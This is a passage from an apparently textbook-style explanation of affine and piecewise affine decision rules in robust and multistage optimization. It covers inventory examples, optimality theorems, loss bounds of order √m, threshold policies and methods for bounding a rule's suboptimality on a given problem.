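In period t, the retailer pays Hₜ for each unit left over or, if stock is negative, Bₜ for each unit that customers are waiting for. Each period's demand can take any value in its own interval, regardless of demand in the other periods, and she wants to minimize the worst-case total cost.

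Dynamic programming solves this problem by working backwards from the last period. It gives a target stock level for each period, and the best policy, known as a base-stock policy, is to order up to the target as far as the limits allow. A graph of the order against the current stock has up to three straight pieces. It is flat where the upper limit applies, slopes down in the middle and is flat again where the lower limit applies. The best policy is therefore usually not affine.

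The holding and shortage costs aren't linear either, since the retailer pays for leftover stock or for a shortage but never for both. A linear program can handle this with two auxiliary quantities, one at least as large as the leftover stock and the other at least as large as the shortage. These quantities must be allowed to depend on demand. In the earlier example, the retailer orders before learning a demand between 0 and 2, and the best order is one unit, with a worst-case cost of 1.5. If the auxiliary quantities are constants, the program adds the cost of leftover stock at zero demand to the cost of a shortage at a demand of 2, although the two can't happen together. Its solution is then to order nothing, which has a worst-case cost of 2.

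Affine auxiliary quantities are enough to find the better order. With one unit in stock, 1 − d/2 is always at least the leftover stock, and d/2 is always at least the shortage. At a cost of 1 per unit left over or short, these two bounds add up to 1 for every d. Adding the order's cost of 0.5 gives the correct figure of 1.5.

The linear program for the warehouse requires both the orders and the auxiliary quantities to be affine. Either restriction could raise the cost.

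### When an affine policy is optimal

Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, proved that neither restriction raises the worst-case cost of this problem. Their theorem has the following conditions:

- The state is a single number, such as the stock. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the decision and a disturbance, with known non-zero weights.
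- Each disturbance ranges over its own interval, independently of the others.
- Each decision must lie between two fixed limits and costs a fixed, non-negative amount per unit.
- The cost of the state is convex and grows without limit in both directions.
- The number of periods is finite, and the objective is the worst-case total cost.

Under these conditions, some policy that is affine in the past disturbances stays within the limits in every outcome and has the same worst-case cost as the best fully adaptive policy. In the notation used earlier, R = V. The theorem still holds if the stock must also stay within limits, provided that some policy can keep it there.

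When the cost of the state is piecewise linear with at most m pieces, the linear program has on the order of mT² variables and constraints. A policy for twelve months is also short, at 78 numbers, because the first order is a constant, the second has a constant and one weight, and so on.

### Why so few corners matter

As we saw with simple polyhedra, an affine rule based on k past demands can match the best reaction at k + 1 suitably placed outcomes. This is enough when the uncertainty set is a simplex, because the worst case under an affine rule lies at a corner and a simplex has only k + 1 corners. A set of k independent intervals forms a box with 2^k corners, but the proof shows that at most k + 1 of them matter for the worst case.

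The argument works forwards in time. Suppose the retailer has placed affine orders for k periods, and an affine function of demand replaces each period's holding or shortage cost. The past then affects the rest of the problem only through the total cost so far and the current stock, which are both affine functions of the k past demands. As those demands range over the box, the possible pairs of cost and stock form a projection of the box onto the plane, which is a polygon with at most 2k corners.

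The worst outcome maximises the sum of the cost so far and the lowest worst-case cost of the remaining months. The second term is a convex function of the stock, so the sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the polygon. For any given stock, a higher cost so far is worse, so we need only consider corners on the high-cost side, and there are at most k + 1 of those after k months. After eleven months, the box has 2,048 corners, but at most 12 of them matter, and the rule for the twelfth order has 12 coefficients.

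A new order that matches the base-stock order at all these corners still changes the polygon and might create a worse corner. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore look at where the corners move when the retailer places the best order. They match the best order at the corners that are still on the high-cost edge, and choose the remaining coefficients so that the other corners fall on straight lines between them. The worst outcome under the affine rule is then no worse than the worst outcome under the best order.

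The rule also stays within the order limits. For each additional unit of stock, the best order falls by between zero and one unit, so the rule's weights on past demand are all non-negative. The rule therefore gives its smallest order when every past demand was at its minimum and its largest when every past demand was at its maximum. It is constructed to match the best order in both cases, and the best order is always within the limits.

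Each weight is the fraction of an earlier period's demand that the order replaces. The fractions for any one period add up to at most one across all later orders. Once the retailer has replaced a period's demand in full, no later order depends on that demand.

### Contracts and more general costs

In 2005, Ben-Tal and colleagues tested affine rules on a more complicated problem, in which a retailer commits to a schedule of orders before the season starts. The retailer pays penalties when an actual order departs from the schedule and when successive commitments differ. According to Delage and Iancu, affine rules were suboptimal in only 2 of 300 simulated instances. Iancu and colleagues cite a later test of a very similar model, in which affine rules were optimal in all 768 instances.

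The penalties make the cost of an order nonlinear, so the theorem above doesn't explain these results. Iancu and colleagues extended the theorem to any convex ordering cost. Once the retailer has fixed her commitments, some affine policy is optimal in the worst case if the ordering and stock costs are convex and each demand ranges over its own interval.

The proof uses a property called supermodularity, which here means that raising demand in one period adds at least as much to the total cost when demand in another period is high as when it is low. The proof divides the box of possible demands into simplices and selects those that contain a worst outcome. On each of these, one affine rule matches the best reaction at every corner. A suitable weighted average of these rules is worst-case optimal for the whole box. The general theorem also allows uncertainty sets with ordering conditions, such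 as "the first disturbance is at least as large as the second".

Dynamic programming already gives the best ordering policy, but affine rules make it easier to choose the commitments. A designer who uses dynamic programming has to solve the ordering problem again for each set of commitments, usually after rounding stock and orders to a grid. With affine rules, if all the costs are jointly convex and piecewise linear, a single linear program finds the best commitments and the ordering rule together. If some of the early decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to sign with a particular supplier, the linear program becomes a mixed-integer program of the same size.

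Limits on the total quantity ordered so far, which the 2005 model includes, can make affine rules suboptimal. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with four periods. Orders cost 1 per unit, holding costs 18.5 and shortage costs 24. Demand can reach 7, 11, 8 and 44 units in the four periods, and total orders after k periods can't exceed 10k. The best fully adaptive policy has a worst-case cost of 838.5. The best affine orders cost 873.2, about 4% more, and the linear program gives 876.1 because its auxiliary costs are affine too. The retailer must track both her stock and her total orders, so the example also shows that the theorem can fail when the state consists of two numbers.

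### The cost on ordinary days

A policy with the best possible worst-case cost can still waste money in other outcomes. Suppose a shop has one unit in stock and will face a demand d between 0 and 2. After seeing the demand, it can order more at 1 per unit. Each unit left over costs 1, and each unit short costs 3. The best reaction is to order what is missing, max(0, d − 1). The affine rule orders d/2.

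| Demand | Best order | Its cost | Affine order | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the worst case, both rules cost 1, while the best fixed order, half a unit, costs 2. When demand is 1, the shop already has exactly what it needs, but the affine rule still orders half a unit, which costs 0.5 to buy and 0.5 to hold. If every demand between 0 and 2 were equally likely, the affine rule would cost 1 on average and the best reaction 0.5.

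The affine rule is worst-case optimal, meaning that its highest cost over all outcomes is as low as possible. The best reaction is also stage-by-stage optimal, meaning that it minimises the worst-case cost of what remains in every situation that can arise. Worst-case optimality is weaker because it allows the agent to waste money in mild outcomes as long as the total stays below the worst case. Delage and Iancu show that, for this kind of problem, any weighted average of the two rules is also worst-case optimal, so there are infinitely many such policies.

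An agent that minimises expected cost doesn't have this freedom, because waste in any outcome with positive probability raises the average. The expected-cost version of the warehouse problem therefore needs piecewise affine rules.

### Solving the problem again at each stage

Iancu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a rational decision maker should never accept a policy that isn't optimal at every stage. They respond by using the affine policy only for its first decision. The retailer solves the linear program, places the first order and discards the rest of the plan. After observing the first period's demand, she solves a new program for the remaining periods, starting from her actual stock, and again places only the first order.

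This removes the waste in the shop example, because once the shop knows that demand is 1, no uncertainty is left and the solution is to order nothing. In the warehouse, each remaining problem satisfies the conditions of the theorem, so the first order in its solution minimises the worst-case cost from that point on. If the best order is unique at every stage, repeated solving reproduces the stage-by-stage optimal policy. If several orders tie for the lowest worst-case cost, the program may pick any of them.

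The original cost guarantee still holds when a new plan is computed after the first demand is known. The rest of the old affine policy is still a possible solution to the new program, so the new plan's worst-case cost can't be higher than the old plan's, and the total never exceeds the original limit. This requires the new program to use the same uncertainty set, restricted to outcomes consistent with what has happened. The coffee-stand owner who moved to a different hotel broke this condition, and his cost rose from $3 to $7.

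Solving again at each stage may not preserve other properties of the original rule. Suppose the shop's supplier wants orders to change by at most half a unit when demand changes by one. The rule d/2 meets this requirement, but solving again produces the policy max(0, d − 1), under which orders rise by a full unit for each unit of demand above 1. A designer who checks the affine rule and then deploys the repeated program has therefore not checked the policy in use. The designer would have to add the supplier's requirement as a constraint in every program or check the resulting policy directly. That policy also depends on the solver returning a correct answer in time at every stage, whereas the original rule needs only a few multiplications.

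### Linear rules in control engineering

Linear policies are also optimal in linear-quadratic control, a well-known problem with many state variables. The state, such as a vehicle's position and velocity, changes linearly with the control and with random noise, and the controller receives noisy linear measurements of it. The cost is quadratic in the state and the control, and the control has no upper or lower limits. If the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the best policy estimates the state as a linear function of all the measurements so far, then multiplies that estimate by a fixed matrix for each stage.

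*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to noise whose distribution is unknown. An adversary chooses the distribution of each noise term from those within a given distance of a known Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The noise terms must have finite variance, and the average product of any two different terms must be zero. The goal is to minimize the expected cost under the worst distribution. For several standard measures of distance, the paper proves that a linear policy is optimal and that the worst distribution is itself Gaussian, with at least as much variance in every direction as the known one.

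The proof bounds the optimal cost from above and below. For the upper bound, the controller may use only affine policies, while the adversary may use a larger set of distributions defined only by their means and variances. For the lower bound, the adversary must choose a Gaussian distribution, and the controller can respond to that choice. The two bounds are equal, so restricting the controller to affine policies does not increase the optimal worst-case cost.

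This result assumes that a single controller remembers every measurement. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample with two controllers that don't share what they observe. In one version, the initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and can shift the state by u, with a penalty of 0.04u². The second controller sees the shifted state through Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and must estimate it, with a penalty equal to the squared error. If the second controller could also see x₀, the first could leave the state alone and the total penalty would be zero.

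Without that information, the best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.96. A simple nonlinear rule for the first controller reduces the total to about 0.404. It moves the state to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if x₀ is negative. Nearly all of the cost comes from this move, because the second controller can then distinguish the two values almost perfectly despite the noise. The best linear rules therefore have more than twice the expected cost of this nonlinear rule, even though the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

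## Linear rules with many constraints, where the loss can grow without limit

Witsenhausen's linear rules do badly because two controllers can't share what they observe. Affine policies can also do badly when a single agent observes everything, and the loss can grow with the number of constraints. Bertsimas and Goyal (2012), in *On the power and limitations of affine policies in two-stage adaptive optimization*, worked out how large this loss can get. They studied the same kind of two-stage problem in which a fixed plan costs at most twice as much as necessary under symmetric uncertainty. The agent makes a decision x, observes m requirements z and reacts with y(z), subject to Ax + By(z) ≥ z. As before, the costs, requirements and decisions are all non-negative, and the set Z of possible requirements is closed, bounded and convex. The main source of the loss is that an affine policy has to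 keep every component of y(z) non-negative in every outcome.

### No loss on a simplex

Suppose Z is a simplex, with m + 1 corners. As with simple polyhedra, exactly one affine rule matches the best fully adaptive policy's reactions at all the corners. Between the corners, the rule's reactions are averages of the corner reactions, so they still meet the linear constraints. Their costs are averages of the corner costs, so none can exceed the highest corner cost. The affine policy therefore has the same worst-case cost as the fully adaptive one, whatever the signs of the entries in A and B. The shared-demand set is a simplex, with one corner for zero demand and one for a full unit at each site, which is why an affine policy costs 1 there while a fixed plan costs m.

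If Z is only roughly a simplex, the loss is limited. Suppose Z contains a simplex S and fits inside κS, which is S with every coordinate multiplied by κ. For each outcome z in Z, z/κ lies in S. The agent can take the decisions that the best affine policy for S makes at z/κ and multiply them all by κ. The resulting policy is still affine in z, meets the requirements, and costs at most κ times as much as the best fully adaptive policy.

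### Two extra corners

Bertsimas and Goyal proved that adding two corners to a simplex is enough to make the best affine policy cost almost twice as much as necessary. To see how, suppose a company assigns repair crews to m sites after learning what each site needs. Each crew costs 1 and provides one unit of cover at its own site and 1/√m of a unit at every other site. Crews can split their time, so fractional crews are allowed.

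The uncertainty set has m + 3 corners. In one, no site needs anything, and in m others, a single site needs one unit. In the last two, every site in one half, northern or southern, needs 1/√m of a unit. A company that reacts freely never needs more than one crew. It sends the crew to the site that needs one unit, or to any site when the need is spread out.

An affine rule can't use distant crews to serve a single site cheaply, so it must give each site a weight close to 1 on its own requirement. When all the northern sites need 1/√m, these weights alone produce √m/2 crews. To cancel most of them, the rule must give each northern site a weight of about −2/m on the requirement of every other northern site. But if just one northern site needs a full unit, these negative weights remove 2/m of a crew from each of the others. The number of crews at a site can't fall below zero, so each site needs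 a constant of at least 2/m. Over all m sites, the constants add up to two crews, which the company pays for even when no site needs anything. The loss factor approaches 2 as the number of sites grows, and it is at least 1.88 with 10,000 sites.

If the need could spread only across all the sites together, weights of −1/m and constants of 1/m would be enough, and the constants would add up to one crew. With k groups of equal size, the factor approaches k as the number of sites grows.

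### A loss of order √m

The loss is much larger if the need can spread over many overlapping groups. Suppose the company has 101 sites, and a crew provides a tenth of a unit of cover at every site other than its own. Either no site needs anything, or one site needs a full unit, or any 100 sites need a tenth of a unit each. The uncertainty set also contains all averages of these outcomes. A company that reacts freely again needs only one crew.

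Relabelling the sites doesn't change the problem, so averaging a rule over all relabellings never raises its worst-case cost. We therefore only need to consider rules that treat the sites alike. Such a rule sends site i

yᵢ = β + λzᵢ + μ × (the total requirement of the other sites)

crews. If its worst-case cost is C, it must satisfy these four conditions:

- C ≥ 101β, which is the cost when no site needs anything.
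- C ≥ 101β + 10λ + 1000μ, which is the cost when 100 sites need a tenth of a unit each.
- 11β + λ + 10μ ≥ 1, so that a site that needs a full unit gets it.
- β + 10μ ≥ 0, so that the site left out of the 100 doesn't receive a negative number of crews.

Multiplying the first condition by 0.495 and the second by 0.505 and adding them gives

C ≥ 101β + 5.05λ + 505μ = 5.05(11β + λ + 10μ) + 45.45(β + 10μ) ≥ 5.05.

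Every affine rule therefore has a worst-case cost of at least 5.05, and the rule with β = 0.05, λ = 0.5 and μ = −0.005 achieves this minimum. With m sites and cover of 1/√(m − 1) at a distance, the same calculation gives a minimum of m/(2√(m − 1)), or about √m/2.

If an affine rule gives each site a weight of 1 on its own requirement and cancels nothing, it sends ten crews when the need is spread out. Weights of −0.01 on the other sites' requirements would cancel these crews, but those requirements add up to 10, so the site left out loses a tenth of a crew. Every site then needs a constant of 0.1, and the company always pays for about ten crews. The best affine rule is a compromise between these two and costs half as much as either.

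Bertsimas and Goyal's example also combines single-site and spread-out outcomes. They proved that, for any δ > 0, the loss factor can be of order m^(1/2−δ), but their proof requires m^δ to exceed 200. With δ = 1/4, this means more than 1.6 billion constraints, and the guaranteed factor at that size is only about 50. *A Tractable Approach for designing Piecewise Affine Policies in Two-stage Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal, 2018) gives a later example with a factor of at least √m/360, which exceeds 1 only when there are more than 129,600 constraints. These thresholds come from generous rounding in the proofs. In the repair-crew example, an affine policy can cost five times as much as necessary with only 101 requirements.

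In the example by Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal, solving the problem again at each stage can't recover the money spent on the first decision. Under any optimal affine policy, that decision alone costs on the order of √m times as much as the entire best fully adaptive policy.

### Why the loss can't exceed 3√m

Bertsimas and Goyal also proved that if A has no negative entries, the best affine policy costs at most 3√m times as much as the best fully adaptive policy. The condition on A means that no first-stage decision makes a later requirement harder to meet. The proof builds an affine policy from the fully adaptive policy's reactions to a small number of outcomes.

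Let hᵢ be the highest value that requirement i can take, and call zᵢ/hᵢ its share. At first, all the requirements are open. We look for an outcome in which the shares of the open requirements sum to more than √m, and add that outcome to a running total. When the running total for requirement i reaches hᵢ, we close it. We repeat until no such outcome is left.

This takes fewer than 2√m outcomes. A requirement's accumulated share is less than 1 while it is open, and the outcome that closes it adds at most 1, so each requirement contributes less than 2. The total over all m requirements is therefore less than 2m, and each outcome adds more than √m to it.

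The affine policy has a constant part and a part that varies with z. The constant part is the sum of the adaptive policy's reactions to the outcomes we collected, which is enough to meet every closed requirement at its highest value. For each open requirement i, the varying part adds the adaptive policy's reaction to an outcome in which that requirement reaches hᵢ, multiplied by zᵢ/hᵢ. The full reaction is enough for hᵢ units, so the scaled version is enough for zᵢ. The fractions zᵢ/hᵢ never add up to more than √m across the open requirements, so the varying part costs at most √m times as much as the adaptive policy. The constant part costs less than 2√m times as much, so the affine policy costs less than 3√m times as much in total.

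The first-stage decision x also needs scaling up, but the agent must choose it before knowing the shares. The policy therefore multiplies x by the largest factor any outcome could require. This is more than milder outcomes need, which is harmless when A has no negative entries but could otherwise violate a constraint. For matrices with negative entries, Bertsimas and Goyal give a different policy with a guarantee of the same order, but it isn't affine.

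If only k of the m requirements are uncertain, the factor is at most 3√k + 1. A single outcome is enough to close all the requirements whose values are known, and the argument above applies to the other k. In a problem with 1,000 constraints and nine uncertain requirements, the limit falls from about 95 to 10.

### Uncertainty sets with a budget

Affine policies do much better in experiments than these limits suggest, partly because of the shape of the uncertainty sets that designers use. A common choice is the budget set described earlier, in which requirements between 0 and 1 add up to at most Γ. This set contains the shared-demand simplex and fits inside the same simplex enlarged by a factor of Γ, so an affine policy costs at most Γ times as much as necessary. The set also contains the outcome in which every requirement equals Γ/m, and no requirement in any outcome is more than m/Γ times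 as large. As we saw earlier, even a fixed plan then costs at most m/Γ times as much as necessary.

The loss factor is therefore at most the smaller of Γ and m/Γ. With 100 requirements, it is at most 5 for a budget of 5 and at most 2 for a budget of 50. The limit is highest, at 10, when the budget is also 10. *On the Performance of Affine Policies for Two-Stage Adaptive Optimization* (2015), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Hoda Bidkhori, gives a more general bound of this kind, which combines a measure of how close the uncertainty set is to a simplex with a measure of how symmetric it is.

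Geometric bounds of this type still reach order √m when Γ = √m. El Housni and Goyal improved on them in *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets* (2018). They showed that if B has no negative entries, the loss factor is at most of order log n/log log n for any budget, where n is the number of second-stage decisions. This bound grows very slowly with n and matches, up to a constant, a known limit on what any efficient algorithm can guarantee for the problem.

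The 101-site repair example shows why a budget helps. There, the requirements can add up to 10, but only if they are spread thinly over 100 sites. A budget of 10 would also allow ten sites to need a full unit each. In that outcome, even a fully adaptive policy would need at least 5.26 crews. A fixed plan that prepares every site for a full unit needs 9.18 crews, so its loss factor falls from 9.18 to at most 1.75. The factor falls because the fully adaptive policy needs many more crews than before, while the fixed plan needs the same number.

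### Random coefficients

The coefficients in B matter as well. El Housni and Goyal (2017), in *Beyond Worst-case*, studied problems in which chance determines these coefficients. They drew each one independently from the same distribution, with values between 0 and b and mean μ. When m and n are large enough, the loss factor is, with probability at least 1 − 1/m, no higher than

b/(μ(1 − ε)), where ε = (b/μ)√(log m/n).

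If the coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then b/μ = 2 and the limit approaches 2 as n grows. For m = n = 100, the formula gives 3.5. The result holds for uncertainty sets of very different shapes, including boxes and sets with a budget.

The proof swaps the roles of the uncertainty and the reaction. By linear programming duality, the minimum cost of reacting to z equals the maximum of w·(z − Ax) over a set W of price lists w. Each list gives every requirement a non-negative price, and at those prices no reaction meets requirements worth more than the reaction costs. We can treat W as the uncertainty set of a new problem in which the agent observes the prices. Bertsimas and de Ruiter had already shown that this problem has the same optimal cost as the original, both for fully adaptive policies and for affine policies.

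We still need to show that W is close to a simplex. El Housni and Goyal first rescale the problem so that every reaction has the same cost per unit, d. No coefficient exceeds b, so W contains every list of prices whose sum is at most d/b. The sum also has an upper limit in W, because each of the n reactions places one limit on the prices. When we average these n limits, the coefficient of each price is close to μ, so the prices in W can't add up to much more than d/μ. W therefore contains a simplex and fits inside the same simplex enlarged by a factor of about b/μ. As we saw at the start, this factor limits the loss.

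The limit is weak when most coefficients are zero. If each coefficient is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, b/μ = 1/p. For p = 0.01, the factor is at least 100, which is worse than 3√m unless there are more than 1,100 constraints. Many practical problems have mostly zero coefficients, because a given warehouse or crew can serve only a few places. El Housni and Goyal proved a limit of order √(log mn) for some distributions with no upper bound, such as the folded normal (the absolute value of a normal variable).

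They also computed the actual loss on random problems with uniform and folded normal coefficients. The affine policies were at most 4% worse than the fully adaptive optimum, so even the limit of 2 is very loose for problems like these.

These results depend on drawing all the coefficients from the same distribution. El Housni and Goyal also constructed a family of random problems in which the distribution varies from one coefficient to another, and the loss factor is of order √m with high probability. The coefficients in the repair crew example follow a regular pattern, with 1 for a crew's own site and 0.1 for all the others, and facility location and network design problems have patterns too. Good results on randomly generated problems are therefore limited evidence about a real network.

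### Rules with a threshold

The affine rule for the repair crews performs badly because it reacts to small and large requirements at the same rate. A threshold fixes this. Suppose the company always keeps one crew on duty, which provides at least 0.1 units of cover at every site. Any site that needs more than 0.1 also gets zᵢ − 0.1 crews of its own. The table shows how many crews each policy uses.

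| Policy | No site needs anything | One site needs a full unit | 100 sites need 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | 9.18 | 9.18 | 9.18 |
| Best affine policy | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Threshold rule | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Fully adaptive policy | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |

The threshold rule is piecewise affine, meaning it follows different affine rules in different parts of the uncertainty set. Each site is either above or below its threshold, so the rule can have up to 2^101 pieces. It is still easy to write down and carry out, because each site needs only one threshold. The cost is convex in z, so the worst case is at a corner, and the table covers every type of corner.

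Thomä, Walther and Schiffer (2022), in *Designing Tractable Piecewise Affine Policies for Multi-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, give an example with a smoother uncertainty set, in which the squares of the m requirements add up to at most 1. The agent can buy a shared reserve, which costs √m per unit and counts towards every requirement, or it can meet each requirement separately at a cost of 1 per unit. With 10,000 requirements, a threshold rule buys 0.1 units of reserve for 10 and covers whatever exceeds 0.1 separately. The excess is largest when 25 requirements equal 0.2 each, and it then costs 2.5, for a total of 12.5. Every affine rule costs at least 99. In general, the affine loss factor in this example is at least

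(4/5)(m^(1/4) − m^(−1/4)),

which is 2.3 for 100 requirements and 7.9 for 10,000. The affine rule fails here for the same reason as with the repair crews, because the uncertainty set contains both a single large requirement and many small ones.

Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal turned the idea into a general method with a guarantee. Suppose Z contains every outcome in which one requirement equals 1 and the rest are zero, and A has no negative entries. The designer picks an outcome v in Z and a number β. The agent always carries out β times the adaptive policy's reaction to v, which covers requirements up to βv. If requirement i exceeds βvᵢ, the agent adds the reaction to a single unit of requirement i, multiplied by the excess. If the excesses never total more than β, the two parts together cost at most 2β times as much as the best fully adaptive policy.

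We can work out β for the set in which the squares add up to at most 1. Let v have 1/√m in every position. The excess is largest when some number k of the requirements equal 1/√k each and the rest are zero, which gives

k(1/√k − β/√m) = √k − kβ/√m.

This is at most √m/(4β), so β = m^(1/4)/2 is large enough, and the policy's objective value is at most m^(1/4) times the optimum. With 10,000 requirements, that is a factor of 10, compared with the general bound of 300 for affine policies.

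The designer can use this method without knowing the best fully adaptive policy. Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal replace Z with a simplex in which every combination of reactions that the rule uses corresponds to a point. This simplex is a dominating set, meaning that for every outcome in Z it contains a point with requirements at least as high. An affine policy is optimal on a simplex, so a linear program with one reaction for each corner finds the best policy there. The agent then observes the actual requirements, finds the point that dominates them and carries out the reaction to that point.

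Thresholds don't always give a better guarantee than an affine policy. With a budget of Γ = √m and v set to Γ/m in every position, the excesses stay below β only if β is at least √m/2. The threshold rule's guarantee is then √m, while the affine policy's limit is only of order log n/log log n. The dominating simplex includes outcomes that the budget excludes, and preparing for them can worsen the guarantee more than the thresholds improve it.

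Extending the method to more stages is harder because the agent must choose its reactions before it has seen all the requirements. Thomä, Walther and Schiffer construct dominating sets for which a linear program can still solve the multi-stage problem, and convert the solution into a policy for the original problem. In their journal version (2024), they describe the resulting limits on the loss as the first, to their knowledge, for the general multi-stage problem with non-negative uncertain requirements. In two sets of experiments, they computed their piecewise affine policies orders of magnitude faster than affine ones, often with comparable or lower costs. They also found weaknesses in the policies and propose adjustments for the most serious.

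*A Note on Piecewise Affine Decision Rules for Robust, Stochastic, and Data-Driven Optimization* improves a popular approximation method for multistage stochastic problems, where the probabilities are known, and reports better policies than the original method for these problems. It also extends the method to robust problems and to problems in which the true distribution is unknown but lies within a given distance of the observed data.

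## Bounding the loss on one particular problem

The best affine rule for the 101 repair sites uses up to 5.05 crews. The general bound of 3√m only guarantees that this is at most 30 times as many as necessary, because the bound has to hold for every problem with 101 requirements, including much worse ones. A bound computed for this problem alone is far tighter. If one site needs a full unit, even a company that knew this in advance would need one crew. So L = 1, and the affine rule uses at most 5.05 times as many crews as necessary.

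The difference can be just as large on ordinary problems. In *A Scenario Approach for Estimating the Suboptimality of Linear Decision Rules*, Hadjiyiannis, Goulart and Kuhn generated 2,000 random problems with 16 constraints and polyhedral uncertainty sets. They calculate that, at that size, a general bound of order √m allows an affine rule's objective value to be up to four times the optimum. The best affine rule was on average 7% above the optimum. A designer who knows only the general bound can't tell whether a plan is 7% or 300% worse than the optimum.

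### Checking the rule first

An instance bound compares a policy's worst-case cost with L, so we first have to check that the policy satisfies every constraint and has the worst-case cost the designer believes it has. For an affine rule and a polyhedral uncertainty set, this takes one linear program per constraint and one more for the cost, as it did for each contingency plan. If Z is a ball of radius r, we don't need a program, because the largest value of the left side of a constraint λ₀ + λ₁z₁ + … + λₘzₘ ≤ 0 is its value at the centre plus r times the length of the vector (λ₁, …, λₘ).

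A rule with thresholds is harder to check because it follows different formulas in different parts of Z. For example, the threshold rule for the repair crews keeps one crew on duty and sends zᵢ − 0.1 more to each site that needs over 0.1. Suppose each requirement is between 0 and 1, the requirements add up to at most 10, and the company owns nine crews. The number of crews in use is highest at a corner of Z, but Z has more than 21 trillion corners.

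A mixed-integer program can search them without listing them. We give each site a yes-or-no variable bᵢ, equal to 1 if the site is above its threshold, and a number wᵢ for the extra crews it receives, with

0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 0.9bᵢ and wᵢ ≤ zᵢ − 0.1bᵢ.

If bᵢ = 0, then wᵢ must be zero. If bᵢ = 1, then wᵢ can be as large as zᵢ − 0.1. The program maximises 1 + w₁ + … + w₁₀₁ − 9, the number of crews the rule requires beyond the company's nine. The maximum is 1, and the solver returns an outcome that produces it, in which ten sites each need a full unit and the rule requires a tenth crew. If the company owned ten crews, the maximum would be zero, which would prove that the rule never requires more crews than the company has. Delage and Iancu describe this check for piecewise linear rules in general.

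Finding a violation is often quicker than ruling one out. While it runs, the solver keeps track of the largest violation found so far and an upper limit on any that might remain. A designer can stop as soon as the largest violation found is positive, but a proof of safety requires the upper limit to fall to zero.

Some policies leave part of the decision open. *Two-stage and Lagrangian Dual Decision Rules for Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Daryalal, Arslan and Bodur) uses an affine rule only for decisions that carry over to later stages, such as how much stock to keep. The agent optimises the remaining decisions, such as which warehouse serves which customer, after it sees the outcome. To check such a policy, we look for the outcome with the highest cost after the agent has made its best remaining decisions. This is a max-min problem, and linear programming duality turns the inner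 minimum into a maximum. If the uncertainty set is a bounded polyhedron, the remaining decisions are continuous and the coefficients of the carried-over decisions are known, the result is again a mixed-integer program.

Daryalal and colleagues also use this check to build the policy. They optimise the policy against a short list of outcomes, search for an outcome in which it does worse than expected, add that outcome to the list and repeat. On 83 problems of locating warehouses and serving customers from them, the procedure always came within 5% of the best policy of this form, and in 69 of them it took only two rounds.

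### Keeping only a few outcomes

The most direct way to compute L is to keep only a finite number of outcomes from the uncertainty set. A two-stage problem then becomes a single linear program, whose variables are one opening decision and a separate reaction to each remaining outcome. Dropping the other outcomes is a relaxation, so L ≤ V. The program grows in proportion to the number of outcomes kept.

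In the example of two sites that share one unit of demand, the best fixed plan costs 2. If we keep the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the company needs to deliver one unit in each outcome, so L = 1 and the fixed plan loses at most 1.

The choice of outcomes matters more when the company has to decide something in advance. Suppose it can deliver before it knows the demand, at 1 per unit, or afterwards, at 2 per unit. If we keep only the outcome (1, 0), the company delivers one unit early to the first site, and L = 1. If we keep both outcomes, early deliveries of x₁ and x₂ lead to costs of at least

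x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − x₁) and x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − x₂).

These two numbers average 2, so at least one is 2 or more, and L = 2. This bound is exact because a company that waits and then delivers what each site demands never pays more than 2.

The example contradicts a theorem by Hadjiyiannis and colleagues that keeping a single worst-case outcome always makes the bound exact. Their proof assumes that no other opening decision would reduce the later cost in that outcome. The theorem is correct when there is no opening decision, but here an early delivery to the right site reduces the later cost from 2 to zero. If the opening decision consists of n numbers and Z is a polyhedron, Helly's theorem on the intersection of convex sets implies that some n + 1 corners of Z are always enough to make the bound exact. Finding them is at least as hard as computing V, because one small linear program over them would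 give V.

Hadjiyiannis and colleagues therefore take their outcomes from the linear program for the best affine rule. Its solution assigns each constraint a multiplier, which measures how much the constraint adds to the cost. For each constraint with a non-zero multiplier, they take one outcome in which the affine rule only just satisfies it. They add one outcome in which the rule's cost is highest, giving at most m + 1 outcomes for m constraints. The best affine rule has the same worst-case cost over this list as over the whole uncertainty set, so any difference between R and L comes from allowing reactions that aren't affine. If the listed outcomes are the corners of a simplex, R and L must be equal, because the best affine rule does as well as any other rule on a simplex. The designer then knows that the affine rule is optimal without computing L.

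The random problems had 16 uncertain numbers. When each ranged over its own interval, the uncertainty set had 65,536 corners, but the method kept at most 17 outcomes. The method's bound equalled the true optimum in half of the problems with polyhedral sets. The bound confirmed that the affine rule was optimal in 99.6% of the problems where it was.

The method can greatly overstate the possible loss when the outcomes that constrain the affine rule are easy for an adaptive policy. Take the earlier project with parallel tasks of length ξ and 1 − ξ, now with two stages, and suppose that the pair (ξ₁, ξ₂) lies in a circle of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2). The best affine schedule takes 2. Outcomes such as (1, 1/2) constrain it, but the project itself takes only 1.5 in these cases, because one stage takes as long as it can and the other as little as it can. The project takes longest, 1.71, when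 both stages run somewhat late. The method gives L = 1.5 and suggests a loss of up to 33%, when the true loss is 17%.

### Averaging the constraints

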